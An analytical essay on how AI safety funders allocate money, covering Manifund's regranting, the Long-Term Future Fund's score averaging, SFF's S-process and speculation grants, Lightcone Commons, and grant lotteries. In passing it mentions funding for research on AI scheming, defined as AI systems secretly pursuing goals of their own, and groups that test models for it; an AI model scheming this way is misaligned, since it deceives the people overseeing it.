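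The cycle supported 88 projects, but funding was as concentrated as if about 16 projects had received equal shares. Without Forethought, this effective number would be about 25. Fourteen regrantors made grants, and their effective number was about eight. Nanda gave roughly $450,000, Joel Becker $350,000 and Ryan Kidd $215,000, which together is about half the money.

Only three of the eight projects in the table mainly do research. The others run forums, recruit and train people, or explain AI to the public. They may be very useful, but funding a film or a blogging fellowship doesn't diversify the field's research.

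Many of the smaller grants funded unusual work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave $40,000 to Synthesizing Standalone World-Models. A world-model is a representation of how the world works, and "standalone" suggests one that exists apart from any agent. Two regrantors gave $30,000 to a project on aligning AI with the interests of nonhuman animals. Another $10,000 went to research on virtue ethics and training, and about $20,000 paid for an independent researcher's "model tinkering." Together with the acausal research, which was large enough to appear in the table, these grants come to about $180,000, or 9 percent of the cycle. Someone else might classify them differently, but few of them seem likely to have survived a vote among several busy grantmakers.

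Becker also gave $38,000 for one person's general career support and $32,000 for another's three-month move into safety research. About half of all the grants were for $5,000 or less, and some were a few hundred dollars for travel to a conference. A foundation could easily spend more on investigating a grant that small than on the grant itself.

The whole cycle was worth about a third of one percent of the $566 million that the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025, so even if every dollar had gone to unusual research, it would barely have changed how the field's money was distributed. Regranting can widen the field noticeably only if larger funders later support some of the new projects it starts, or if the programs become much bigger.

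The concentration within Manifund's portfolio is also partly defensible. Larsen and Lauren Mangla, another regrantor, both gave to Lightcone partly because they thought it had trouble raising money from the usual funders. Nanda thought the blogging fellowship had been overlooked in the existing system. If they were right, regrantors can send the field's money where it wouldn't otherwise have gone, even when several of them choose the same project.

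But the regrantors may not have reached these conclusions independently. All five grants to Forethought date from February 2026. In March, four regrantors each gave exactly $10,000 to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI. The dashboard doesn't show whether they discussed these grants, but Manifund describes one regrantor's support influencing others in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was the first to fund Timaeus, and Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his endorsement. Richardson considers support from several regrantors to be extra evidence that a project is good, but that evidence is weaker when the later regrantors have already read the first one's reasons. A program could keep those reasons private for a week or two and ask other interested regrantors to write down their views before reading them. This would cause some delay, which matters in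 a program that values speed.

Regrantors with a specialized focus can also end up giving leftover money to familiar organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. He explained that he had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, but still thought Lightcone was worth supporting. Letting regrantors carry over unspent budgets may lead to fewer grants like this one, although more regrantors might then spend nothing.

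### The early hits and the 53-fold return

Manifund argues that a few large successes can justify the whole program. It lists six.

Timaeus received $143,000 in 2023 from Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. It was the first funding for the group's research on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The group later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

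Rob Long received $7,200 from Becker in October 2023 for five weeks of work on AI consciousness. Long had been wondering whether to ask AI labs for model access for research. Without the grant, he would have spent the time applying for jobs. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game, and its first funding was $2,500. Its founders turned it into infrastructure for interpretability research that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 around the same time, released the software library SAE Lens, and collaborated with Neuronpedia. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

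Hendrycks gave $190,000 to pay consultants to write questions for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. Researchers who work on unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) now use the benchmark as a standard test. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, received $38,000 when its annual budget was $35,000, and it now has five full-time staff.

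Apollo Research received $335,000 and became one of the best-known groups that test models for scheming. Manifund is less excited about this grant because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

The list is impressive for a total of about $740,000. Several recipients were unknown or had no organization behind them, and the grants were too small for most foundations to bother with. Long's work on AI consciousness and the early work on developmental interpretability also differed from most of what the field was funding, so they are among the best examples of regranting broadening the portfolio.

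Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim about Timaeus. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all its donors in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the entire regranting program's budget to date of $5.2 million.

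The biggest problem with this calculation is that it treats later funding as research value. A startup's valuation is an estimate of its future profits, which its investors own a share of, whereas a grant is money that a charity will spend, so it is a cost to the funder. If Resolution spent the full $160 million and discovered nothing, the calculation would still give a 53-fold return.

The number also depends heavily on assumptions. Manifund calls 20 percent conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 50 percent the return would be 133-fold, and at 5 percent it would be 13-fold. Manifund also assumes that the organization sells the same share of its "impact equity" each year, but doesn't account for dilution. If Timaeus had issued new shares equal to 20 percent of the total in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first donors would have kept about half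 their original stake, and the return would fall to about 27-fold.

Even if the figure were right, it would not show that regrantors are better than other funders. Manifund treats all 2023 donations to Timaeus as a single round, so the same 53-fold return applies to the roughly $455,000 that SFF gave later that year.

The value of the regrants also depends on what would have happened without them. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, though this wasn't guaranteed. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the money let the group start months earlier, and he is "pretty sure" that public support from the regrantors helped it win later grants. These are real benefits, but they don't make the regrantors responsible for the full $7.6 million. For this one grant to pay back the whole $5.2 million budget, the regrants would have to have caused about 68 percent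 of its supposed value. If they caused 10 percent, they would be worth $760,000, which would still be a good return on $143,000 if the other assumptions held.

Manifund also chose its six examples of success afterwards, with help from an AI model that ranked past grants by how well they had turned out. These examples represent about 15 percent of the money the program has given out. It is fair to judge a fund that takes risks by its best results, but any funder with a few hundred early grants will have some successes. A fairer test would compare all of the program's 2023 grants, including the failures, with the early grants that the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF made that year. It would help if the raters didn't know which funder made each grant.

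Later funding from Coefficient Giving is a particularly awkward measure of success for a program meant to diversify the field, because regrantors do well on it by predicting what the largest funder will want in three years. A project that Coefficient Giving never funds scores zero, even if it is the only one that turns out to be right. The measure makes sense if the goal is to find good projects early for large funders. For diversification, it would be better to look at what a project found and whether anyone else was trying the same thing.

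Richardson's review is more useful to someone running a program than the list of hits, because it includes three grants that didn't fit well: the one for the CAIS platform, $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization that already had several funders. Chen noticed a pattern in which a single, very busy regrantor makes a large grant to an established organization. He didn't think such grants were always wrong, and SaferAI had a good reason to seek other funding because it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Four grants in the 2025 cycle were for $100,000 or more, and together they made up a quarter of the money. One went to Lyptus, an early-stage group, so size alone doesn't make a grant a bad fit.

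Regrantors can also wait for each other to make a grant. Chen remembers a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, when everyone thought the projects were obviously good but hoped someone else would fund them.

### Whom the regrantors know

The most serious objection to regranting as a way to diversify is that the new decision makers may know the same people as the old ones. In 2023, a commenter said that the first cohort seemed to have nobody from Africa or Latin America, and suggested adding people from the humanities and a skeptic who would fund criticism of the field. Weinberg and Chen agreed that the group was too centered on the San Francisco Bay Area. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America, but that this had basically no effect on what he funded. Location is probably a poor proxy for what matters, which is whether regrantors hear about different projects and judge them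 differently.

Most of the 2025 cohort came from well-known organizations in the field, such as Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo Research. One member, Aidan O'Gara, already made grants at Longview Philanthropy. Manifund says many of the cohort started out as its grantees.

Manifund published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors for 2026, not all of whom had agreed. Seven work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Others are current or former grantmakers at Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and two signed the Future Fund's resignation statement. Four are listed as founders or successful grantees who got early funding from Manifund. Manifund likes the idea of successful grantees choosing the next ones, but this can make a network more closed, because people who succeeded with one approach may look for others like themselves.

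The list has a category for people who would bring in different fields, countries, organizations or age groups. The only person in that category is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research center where two of the earlier regrantors have also worked. Manifund admits it needs more people in this category.

The main argument for regranting within the usual networks is that they still contain information professional grantmakers don't have, since people in the same community can know different individuals. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in a training program, so he knew more about him than a donor could have learned from a proposal. Becker found out that Long was unsure about asking for a small amount of help and solved the problem with a $7,200 grant.

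Manifund also argues that there are too few professional grantmakers to look at everything, and that foundations are hard to expand because they have to hire, train and manage staff. A part-time regrantor can start much more easily, and many people's first $100,000 of grants may be better than a professional's last $100,000. This seems plausible in a field where a few dozen grantmakers are trying to give away over a billion dollars a year. But even if regranting finds more good projects, they could rest on the same assumptions as the existing ones.

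Manifund has changed its approach to inviting professional grantmakers as regrantors. In 2025, it mostly avoided inviting them, but made an exception for O'Gara because he could make small, quick grants that Longview would not. In 2026, it said it was excited to invite people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, since they often see projects that are too small, strange or off-topic for their employers. A personal budget can let grantmakers fund unusual projects that their institution's rules would exclude, but it doesn't change their beliefs about which research is promising.

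An organizer who mainly wants different beliefs could reserve some budgets for people none of the current regrantors know, and find them through a public application. The Future Fund took applications and assigned people, partly at random, either to a discretionary budget or to a role in which they could only recommend grants. The organizer would know less about the judgment of strangers, so it makes sense to start them with smaller budgets and accept that more of their grants will fail.

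## Panels that let one judge fund a project

A regrantor decides alone, but most funders ask several people to judge a project and then combine their opinions. How they combine them affects which projects get money, even with the same judges and applications. Averaging favors projects that no judge dislikes, while a champion rule, which lets one judge fund a project, favors those with at least one strong supporter.

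### Averaging at the Long-Term Future Fund

At the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead assessor studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). Other fund managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold rose over time as applications improved and donations fell.

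| Period | Threshold | Six-month budget that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | about $5 million |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | between $1 million and $5 million |

A higher threshold reduces the number of grants and makes it more likely that one manager's low score will block a project others support. If two managers give a project the maximum of +5 and a third gives it −2, the average is 2.67, which was enough until July 2023 but not afterwards. A project that one manager scored +5 and two others scored 0 would have failed at every threshold in the table.

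The fund said it tried to be "very willing to fund weird things" that its grantmakers believed in. Since only the lead assessor had to give a score, an odd project could presumably pass because one person was enthusiastic about it, if nobody else scored it. Enthusiasm from people outside the fund counted for less. Linch Zhang, one of the fund managers, described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate who wants 6 to 12 months of support for a project that excites a fairly prominent mentor but not the fund's managers or advisers. He thought the median application of this kind would score a little below the 2.5 threshold and just above the old threshold of 2.0.

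### The same scores under two rules

In this invented example, three judges score four projects on the fund's scale, and there is money for one.

| Project | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3.0** | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 | −3 | 1.0 | **5** |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |

Averaging the judges' scores selects project A, which all three find acceptable, while a champion rule selects project B, which Judge 1 loves and Judge 3 thinks is harmful or a waste of money.

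Which choice is better depends on why the judges disagree. If Judge 1 has misread the proposal for B, averaging corrects the mistake. If Judge 1 accepts a premise that the others reject, averaging hides the panel's only information about a different kind of bet. A funder that always averages will tend to fund projects that look reasonable under the panel's most common premises, and projects that share premises are the most likely to fail together.

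Under a champion rule, a larger panel is more likely to fund a bad project. Suppose each judge has a 5 percent chance of championing a particular bad project. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one judge champions it is 14 percent with three judges and 46 percent with twelve. So a champion's power needs a limit, either a fixed number of uses or a fixed amount of money. A judge who has to give up something else to fund a project will probably read the proposal more carefully.

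Some science funders use a "golden ticket," which lets a reviewer fund one proposal even if the rest of the panel disagrees. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment program, in which reviewers also don't see applicants' names. Because the program combines golden tickets with anonymous review, it is hard to isolate the effect of the tickets. There also seems to be little public evidence on whether projects funded with golden tickets turn out better or worse than others.

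A funder could test this by honoring a random half of the tickets and following up on all the ticketed proposals, including the ones it didn't fund. It would also have to decide what share of its grants tickets could determine. Ten reviewers with one ticket each could determine up to a quarter of a 40-grant round.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses money to limit the judges who champion projects. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed its S-process. The fund says the "S" stands for "simulation" because judges and funders use an app to see where the money would go under different assumptions. A round has five main steps.

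1. The funder and the organizers choose the judges, called recommenders. Earlier rounds had six, and recent ones have had twelve.
2. Each recommender states how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be and how the value of further dollars declines. This is called a marginal value function.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers. The funder does something similar for the recommenders, by stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
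4. An algorithm allocates the money. As Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in four rounds, describes it in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), everyone takes turns giving to the best opportunity they have left.
5. The funder looks at the result and makes the final decision, including any changes.

To see how the fourth step differs from averaging, suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000 to allocate in turns of $50,000. The numbers below show how much each of them values a dollar in a project's first, second and third $50,000, whoever provides it.

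| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values | Result if they take turns | Result if their values are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Y | 7, 5, 4 | 9, 6, 5 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Z | 3, 1, 0 | 7, 3, 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Ana first funds X, which she values at 8, and Ben funds Y, which he values at 9. On her second turn, Ana chooses more money for X (6) over more for Y (5). Ben then chooses Z (7) over more for Y (6). If the panel averaged the judges' values instead, Y would get three of the four payments because both judges like it, and X would get nothing because Ben values it at zero, which halves its average.

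Ana benefits here from Ben's support for Y because it lets her spend everything on X. This gives judges a reason to understate how much they like popular projects, hoping someone else will pay for them. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system a little but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. The risk of being noticed deters judges only if they can see each other's numbers and care about their reputations.

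### What the S-process has funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that the system is meant to favor projects that excite at least one recommender, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Readers can roughly check this against the published results, which show how much funding each of three tracks recommended. The Main Track had six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each.

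In 2024, 36 of the 80 entries got all of their recommended money from a single track. They received $6.4 million, about a third of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 entries, 30 of which depended on a single track and received $4.5 million, or 13 percent of the total. Recommenders crossed track boundaries much more in 2025, so the drop doesn't mean they agreed more. A track also contains several people, and the tables don't show whether one or all of them supported a project.

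In 2025, the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 for Principles of Intelligence, which draws on the study of biological and social systems, and the Main Track recommended $12,000. The Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group got $689,000 from the Freedom Track and $17,000 from the Main Track. Both could easily have received much less if SFF had averaged the two tracks. But $994,000 of the money for Principles of Intelligence was a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if outside donors also contribute. Matching is meant to bring in more donors, but it also requires a project with one champion on the panel to find support elsewhere.

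Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, but disendorsed grants have still been recommended for funding. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute was recommended for $119,000, all of it from the Freedom Track, despite two disendorsements. In 2025, the company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000, also despite two disendorsements.

The S-process also includes some averaging, through a simulated judge that the organizers add. This judge, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, uses the average of the other judges' values. It accounted for 9 percent of the money in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. In 2024, it was the only source of support for The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab, which received $194,000 in total. A pure champion rule would not have funded these projects, because several judges liked them moderately but none put them near the top. A project that received nothing from the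 simulated judge didn't necessarily have a low average score, since it may already have had enough money from others.

SFF's 2025 money was spread about as widely as if 43 grantees had received equal amounts. Manifund's latest regranting cycle also supported 88 projects, but the equivalent figure was only about 16. SFF had about 17 times as much to give, so a single large grant took up a smaller share of its total.

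*SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, an outside breakdown of the round, puts 86 percent of the funding in AI and 7 percent in biosecurity, but the AI category includes a lot of policy and public communication. Three of the four largest recommendations went to a forecasting group, a policy institute and a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Many of the smaller ones were for unusual theoretical research that a more conventional panel might have declined, such as work by John Wentworth ($258,000) and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory ($140,000).

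The judges' networks also limit which projects they can champion. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, noted that most of the money in his first round went to organizations explicitly branded as part of effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety funders come. SFF has since tried to correct for this with separate tracks. In 2026, it added themed rounds, which *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes as intended for work that previous rounds may not have supported. A reserved budget is a simple way to ensure that a few judges with different interests can fund something.

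The funder still decides how much influence each champion has. SFF expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but its three recommenders directed $14 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. The increase may have been a good decision, but a project's chances depended heavily on how much one donor trusted its champion.

### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a form of regranting alongside its panels. In February 2025, *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* described about 40 "speculators" with a combined budget of around $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. A speculator can make a grant as little as a week after the application. Applicants still fill out the full form, so the speed comes from letting one person decide.

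Applicants also need one of these grants to be guaranteed consideration by the panel in a round, although recommenders can admit others. The first filter is therefore a champion rule, since any one of about 40 speculators can get a project considered. This gives unusual projects a good chance as long as the speculators differ from one another.

If the panel later recommends more than the speculator gave, SFF pays the difference. If it recommends less, the applicant keeps the speculation grant. Speculators sometimes back projects that the panel values much less. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, for example, had a $480,000 speculation grant in 2024, but the panel recommended only $32,000. Speculators' grants exceeded the panel's recommendations by $850,000 in total that year and by $590,000 in 2025.

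However, SFF adjusts their budgets according to the panel's judgment of their grants. In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute. The panel decides that her grant was worth as much as $33,000 spent as well as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has chosen to return three times this value, so Alice gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 for future grants. If the panel had valued the same grant at $5,000, she would have got back $15,000 and had $165,000 left.

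SFF calls these adjustments "impact futures." They reward speculators for finding projects before the panel does and give a funder feedback within months instead of years. But, like judging regrantors by later funding, they penalize a speculator who correctly disagrees with the panel, unless the panel changes its mind before the next round. Alice can back projects that the panel dislikes, but not for long. A funder that wants speculators to contribute judgments that differ from the panel's could exempt part of each budget from the adjustment, or revisit old grants after several years.

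### Lightcone Commons

The S-process has been slow and demanding for participants. The 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after the first filter, and recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it, or about nine minutes per application before subtracting time for meetings. Mowshowitz says he has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another 2026 recommender calls the process bad for both applicants and recommenders, but guesses that the grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same money. With so little time per application, recommenders probably champion people and projects they already know.

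Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announces a program of the same name, with a funding round planned every three months instead of once a year and recommendations two months after each deadline. Applicants answer four questions and don't need a speculation grant first. Judges, called evaluators, rank the projects they would fund and can ignore applications outside their expertise.

Several funders can join a round, follow any mix of evaluators, or choose projects themselves. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, suppose one would fund a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. If their budgets are equal, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If the first funder pretended not to want the project, the second would pay for all of it, so funders still have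 an incentive to hide their interest. By default, everyone on the platform can see the evaluators' rankings, which should discourage this.

Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant. This makes it a purer champion rule than most, and it means that a project can go ahead even if every other participant thinks it is harmful. (Habryka's organization can refuse to handle a payment itself, but the funder can then pay directly.)

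Evaluators should make better judgments if they can specialize, but an application in a field that none of them covers may get little attention after the initial screening. The range of evaluators therefore matters even more than at SFF. Habryka selects them personally, although funders can bring their own. Evaluators also earn 2 percent of the money that follows their advice, or $40,000 on $2 million. This pays for serious work, but it also rewards them for holding opinions that funders already find convincing. A new donor who wants to widen the field would do better to bring an evaluator from outside it than to give more money through the most popular evaluators.

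### Whether judges should use written criteria

Both kinds of panel largely let the judges decide what makes a project good. One critic, whose advocacy group several AI safety funders had turned down, argues that this makes their decisions informal and hard to check. A score from −5 to +5 expresses a general impression as a number, which makes it look more rigorous than it is. In the critic's previous work on grants for homelessness services, panels used written rubrics that gave a set number of points for each goal and explained how to earn them. Applicants knew what funders wanted, and funders could notice when they were favoring something for reasons they would not defend in public.

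The critic has an obvious interest in the matter but is right that an unexplained score is hard to learn from. If most of a panel's members are researchers, they may prefer research proposals without realizing it, and averaging their scores won't remove that shared bias.

The case against rubrics is that they fix the criteria for a good proposal in advance. Suppose a rubric gives up to 30 points for track record, 30 for a clear plan and 40 for the importance of the idea. An established team with a modest idea might score 25, 25 and 15, a total of 65. A newcomer with an unfamiliar approach and a vague plan could score 5, 15 and 40, a total of 60, and lose despite full marks for the idea. A rubric also makes judges score more alike, because they all apply the same weights, which defeats the purpose of choosing judges with different views.

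A Long-Term Future Fund manager defended the fund's lack of common criteria on those grounds, saying that it deliberately chose people with different principles. Lightcone Commons doesn't require a rubric either, and Habryka wants evaluators to have more freedom in how they work. SFF's rubric was less restrictive than he had believed. It was an optional checklist for improving recommenders' notes.

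The critic's proposal would also let judges overrule the points if they explained why, which would work reasonably well with a champion rule. A funder could set written standards for conflicts of interest, possible harms and whether the budget makes sense, and let each judge decide which ideas are promising. Anyone who champions a project would have to write down which premise it depends on, why the other judges doubt it, and what result would show that those judges were right. This would take a champion perhaps an hour per project, and it would give the funder a record of its shared premises that a list of scores can't provide.

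## Lotteries: drawing lots for grants or for who decides

If a panel's members share a blind spot, neither averaging their scores nor letting each of them champion a project will correct it. Some funders instead leave part of the decision to chance. Partial randomization draws lots among screened applications, so judges don't have to make distinctions they can't make reliably. A donor lottery draws lots to decide who directs a pool of money, and the winner then has enough to make a serious search for projects worthwhile.

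### Drawing lots among applications

Partial randomization starts like any other grant round, with staff removing ineligible applications and reviewers deciding which of the rest are good enough to fund. The draw that follows needs only simple tools. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, used a toy bingo set that cost about $50, and the Health Research Council of New Zealand (HRC) uses a random number function in Excel.

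*Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, describes these two schemes and two more, at the Austrian Science Fund and the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF). In the UK, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, and the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) also draw lots. The schemes differ mainly in how much they leave to chance.

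| Funder | What enters the draw | What skips the draw |
|---|---|---|
| HRC | Every proposal that reviewers consider transformative and viable | Nothing |
| British Academy | Every proposal above a quality threshold | Nothing |
| Volkswagen Foundation (2017 to 2020) | Every sound proposal | The jury's 15 to 20 favorites |
| Austrian Science Fund | Proposals worth funding that the jury didn't pick | Up to 12 jury picks |
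| NERC | The second-highest tier | The highest tier |
| SNSF | Near-ties at the funding line | Everything clearly above the line |

A low threshold for entering the lottery lets in more variety but also more weak projects. The best threshold depends on how well reviewers can tell applications apart, which may be less well than they think. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) gives Australian figures on how much a proposal's success depends on the luck of which reviewers it gets. Nine percent of proposals always won funding, 29 percent sometimes did, and 61 percent never did. Based on these figures, a funder could fund the 9 percent directly, draw lots among the 29 percent, and reject the rest.

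A single panel can't tell which group a proposal belongs to, though. SNSF's panels looked for a natural gap in the scores around the funding line and often had trouble finding one. SNSF then developed a statistical ranking that accounts for missing votes and each panelist's scoring habits. It also estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is, and proposals that it can't separate from the funding line are candidates for the draw. A small fund could use a cruder method, giving the same applications to two pairs of reviewers and drawing lots among those that only one pair would fund.

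Letting the best proposals skip the draw avoids losing an outstanding one to bad luck, and HRC's applicants said they wanted this. It also lets the panel fund its own preferences first. In Austria the jury fills up to half the places this way, and that half can be as narrow as it was before the lottery. The Volkswagen Foundation included its jury's favorites in the draw with the other sound proposals, so that the drawn group would represent the whole pool and evaluators could compare it with the jury's choices.

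Funders also disagree about what to tell applicants. The Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund don't tell winners whether the jury or the draw selected them, because they fear that people would think less of lottery winners. SNSF tells everyone, and it writes to those who lose the draw that it would have funded them if it had had more money. HRC tells those who lose its draw that they were "fundable but not funded." An AI safety funder should probably follow SNSF or HRC, because applicants can show such a letter to other donors. With the applicants' permission, it could also give regrantors a list of those who lost the draw.

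### What a draw can and can't admit

A lottery can only select from the applications that pass screening, so on average its winners resemble that pool. Suppose a funder has 20 grants to award and receives 100 applications, 80 familiar and 20 unusual. Reviewers pass 52 of the familiar ones (65 percent) but only 8 of the unusual ones (40 percent). Assume that if they ranked the 60 that passed, one unusual project would make the top 20 and none would make the top 10.

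| How the funder fills the 20 places | Unusual projects funded, on average |
|---|---|
| Takes the top 20 | 1 |
| Takes the top 10 and draws 10 from the other 50 | 1.6 |
| Draws all 20 from the 60 that passed | 2.7 |
| Draws all 20, after a screen that passes 65 percent of both kinds | 4 |

Replacing the ranking with a full draw adds 1.7 unusual projects, and making the screen even-handed adds another 1.3. The 12 unusual projects that the original screen rejected have no chance of funding under any of the first three rules.

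Luck also matters a lot in a single round. Under the second rule, there is a 14 percent chance that the draw picks no unusual projects. Reserving places for them would be more reliable, but the funder would have to know what it has been overlooking. The Volkswagen Foundation preferred a draw to quotas for this reason.

In AI safety, reviewers who screen proposals before the draw could easily apply the premise they share. A reviewer who expects future systems to resemble today's language models may reject work on other kinds of AI as irrelevant, so it never enters the draw. HRC tries to keep its screen simple by asking three reviewers whether an anonymous proposal is transformative and whether it is viable, without any scores. But all three must agree that it is transformative, or a majority must accept it after discussing a split case, so one skeptic can make it harder for an unusual idea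 to pass even in a scheme designed for such ideas.

A funder could deal with this by giving each judge a golden ticket, which lets them back a project the other judges dislike. The Volkswagen jury used its tickets in only a few cases, and nobody on the Austrian jury used one in the first two rounds. Judges may be reluctant to overrule their colleagues and spend a whole grant on such a project. A ticket that only put the project into the draw would be easier for everyone to accept, so judges might use it more.

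### What the trials measured

In 2022, the British Academy began one of the largest trials of grant lotteries, with grants of up to £10,000. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70 percent, and about 60 percent of applicants passed the screen in each round. Applicants and award holders also became more diverse.

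| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

In both groups, the share of awards rose by as much as the share of applications, and the gap between the two stayed the same. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from who applied, and less from the draw treating applicants more equally than reviewers had. The draw may have helped a little with geography. Researchers who were independent or based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London went from 85 to 87 percent of awards, although the Academy reports no change in their applications. (It says that the number didn't change, but with so many more applications overall it presumably means the share.)

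An earlier report, the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023), said that award holders came from 93 institutions, some of which had never received one of these grants. It warned that later rounds might look different.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compare the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programs, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the draw from other changes in British universities. They find about 500 additional applicants a year, with a particularly large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy and Barnett advocates funding lotteries, but the comparison is sensible. The study covers applicants' characteristics, and Thomas and colleagues mention "diversity of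 ideas" only as something a larger pool might bring.

More applications also have drawbacks. If the number of grants stays the same, a 70 percent rise in applications cuts the average applicant's chance of winning by about 41 percent, and all the extra applicants spend time applying. SNSF saw no such rise. Its draw decided only 12 proposals in the 2019 pilot, about 4 percent of the total, and eight of them won. A draw probably attracts new people only when it decides a large part of the outcome.

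*NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’*, an analysis by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, compares 605 applications made after the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) introduced partial randomization with 605 made under the previous schemes. Gaps in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were all smaller under the new scheme, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Even if nothing had really changed, there would be a one in eight chance of all three gaps shrinking.

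The analysts also worked out what other draws from the same pool would have produced.

| Gap in award rates | With a middling draw | With the actual draw |
|---|---|---|
| Men over women | about 4 points | about 2 points |
| White applicants over others | about 12 points | about 9 points |
| No declared disability over declared disability | about 8 points | about 7 points |

NERC was lucky, and another draw could easily have left the gaps wider. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals could not have narrowed them much, because reviewers had already created most of the gaps when they sorted proposals into tiers. No applicant under 30 reached the draw, although fewer than five had applied.

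The Volkswagen Foundation's evaluation comes closest to measuring the variety of projects. The foundation introduced its draw partly because consensus on the jury had produced a narrower range of topics than it expected. The preliminary evaluation found that the draw led to riskier proposals and more diverse projects. But much of the evidence comes from surveys of grantees, and the evaluation left out unsuccessful applicants. Of the grantees surveyed, 84 percent thought the draw encouraged risky proposals, and 56 percent worried that it could let in weaker ones. The foundation also increased the budget to double the number of grants when it introduced the draw, which would probably have widened the range of topics anyway.

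In Austria, the jury still found the first round of applications rather conservative and "too safe." But one board member noticed that the biomedical proposals she read had no preliminary results, unlike those in the fund's other programs. The promise of a draw may therefore have changed what some people proposed, but no one has measured how much.

In a survey of HRC's applicants, 63 percent found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25 percent were against it, but winners were overrepresented among respondents and liked it more. Three-quarters said they had spent no less time on their applications, since they still had to pass the screen. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) studied a very small trial at the University of Leeds, in which six of 26 eligible applications went into a draw for one grant. Participants saw modest gains in efficiency and fairness, but some also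 found the method blunt and unfair.

A draw also creates a control group of applicants who were good enough to win but got nothing, which may be the best reason for an AI safety funder to try one. HERC, a health economics center at Oxford, describes how researchers used HRC's draws to follow 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). These intervals are wide, so the grants could have helped a good deal or not at all.

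An AI safety funder could ask people who lost the draw whether they did the project anyway, with whose money, and how much later. Their answers would show how many of the funder's grants were counterfactual. Nobody could establish whether Manifund's grant to Timaeus was. A funder making a dozen grants a year would need several years to learn much.

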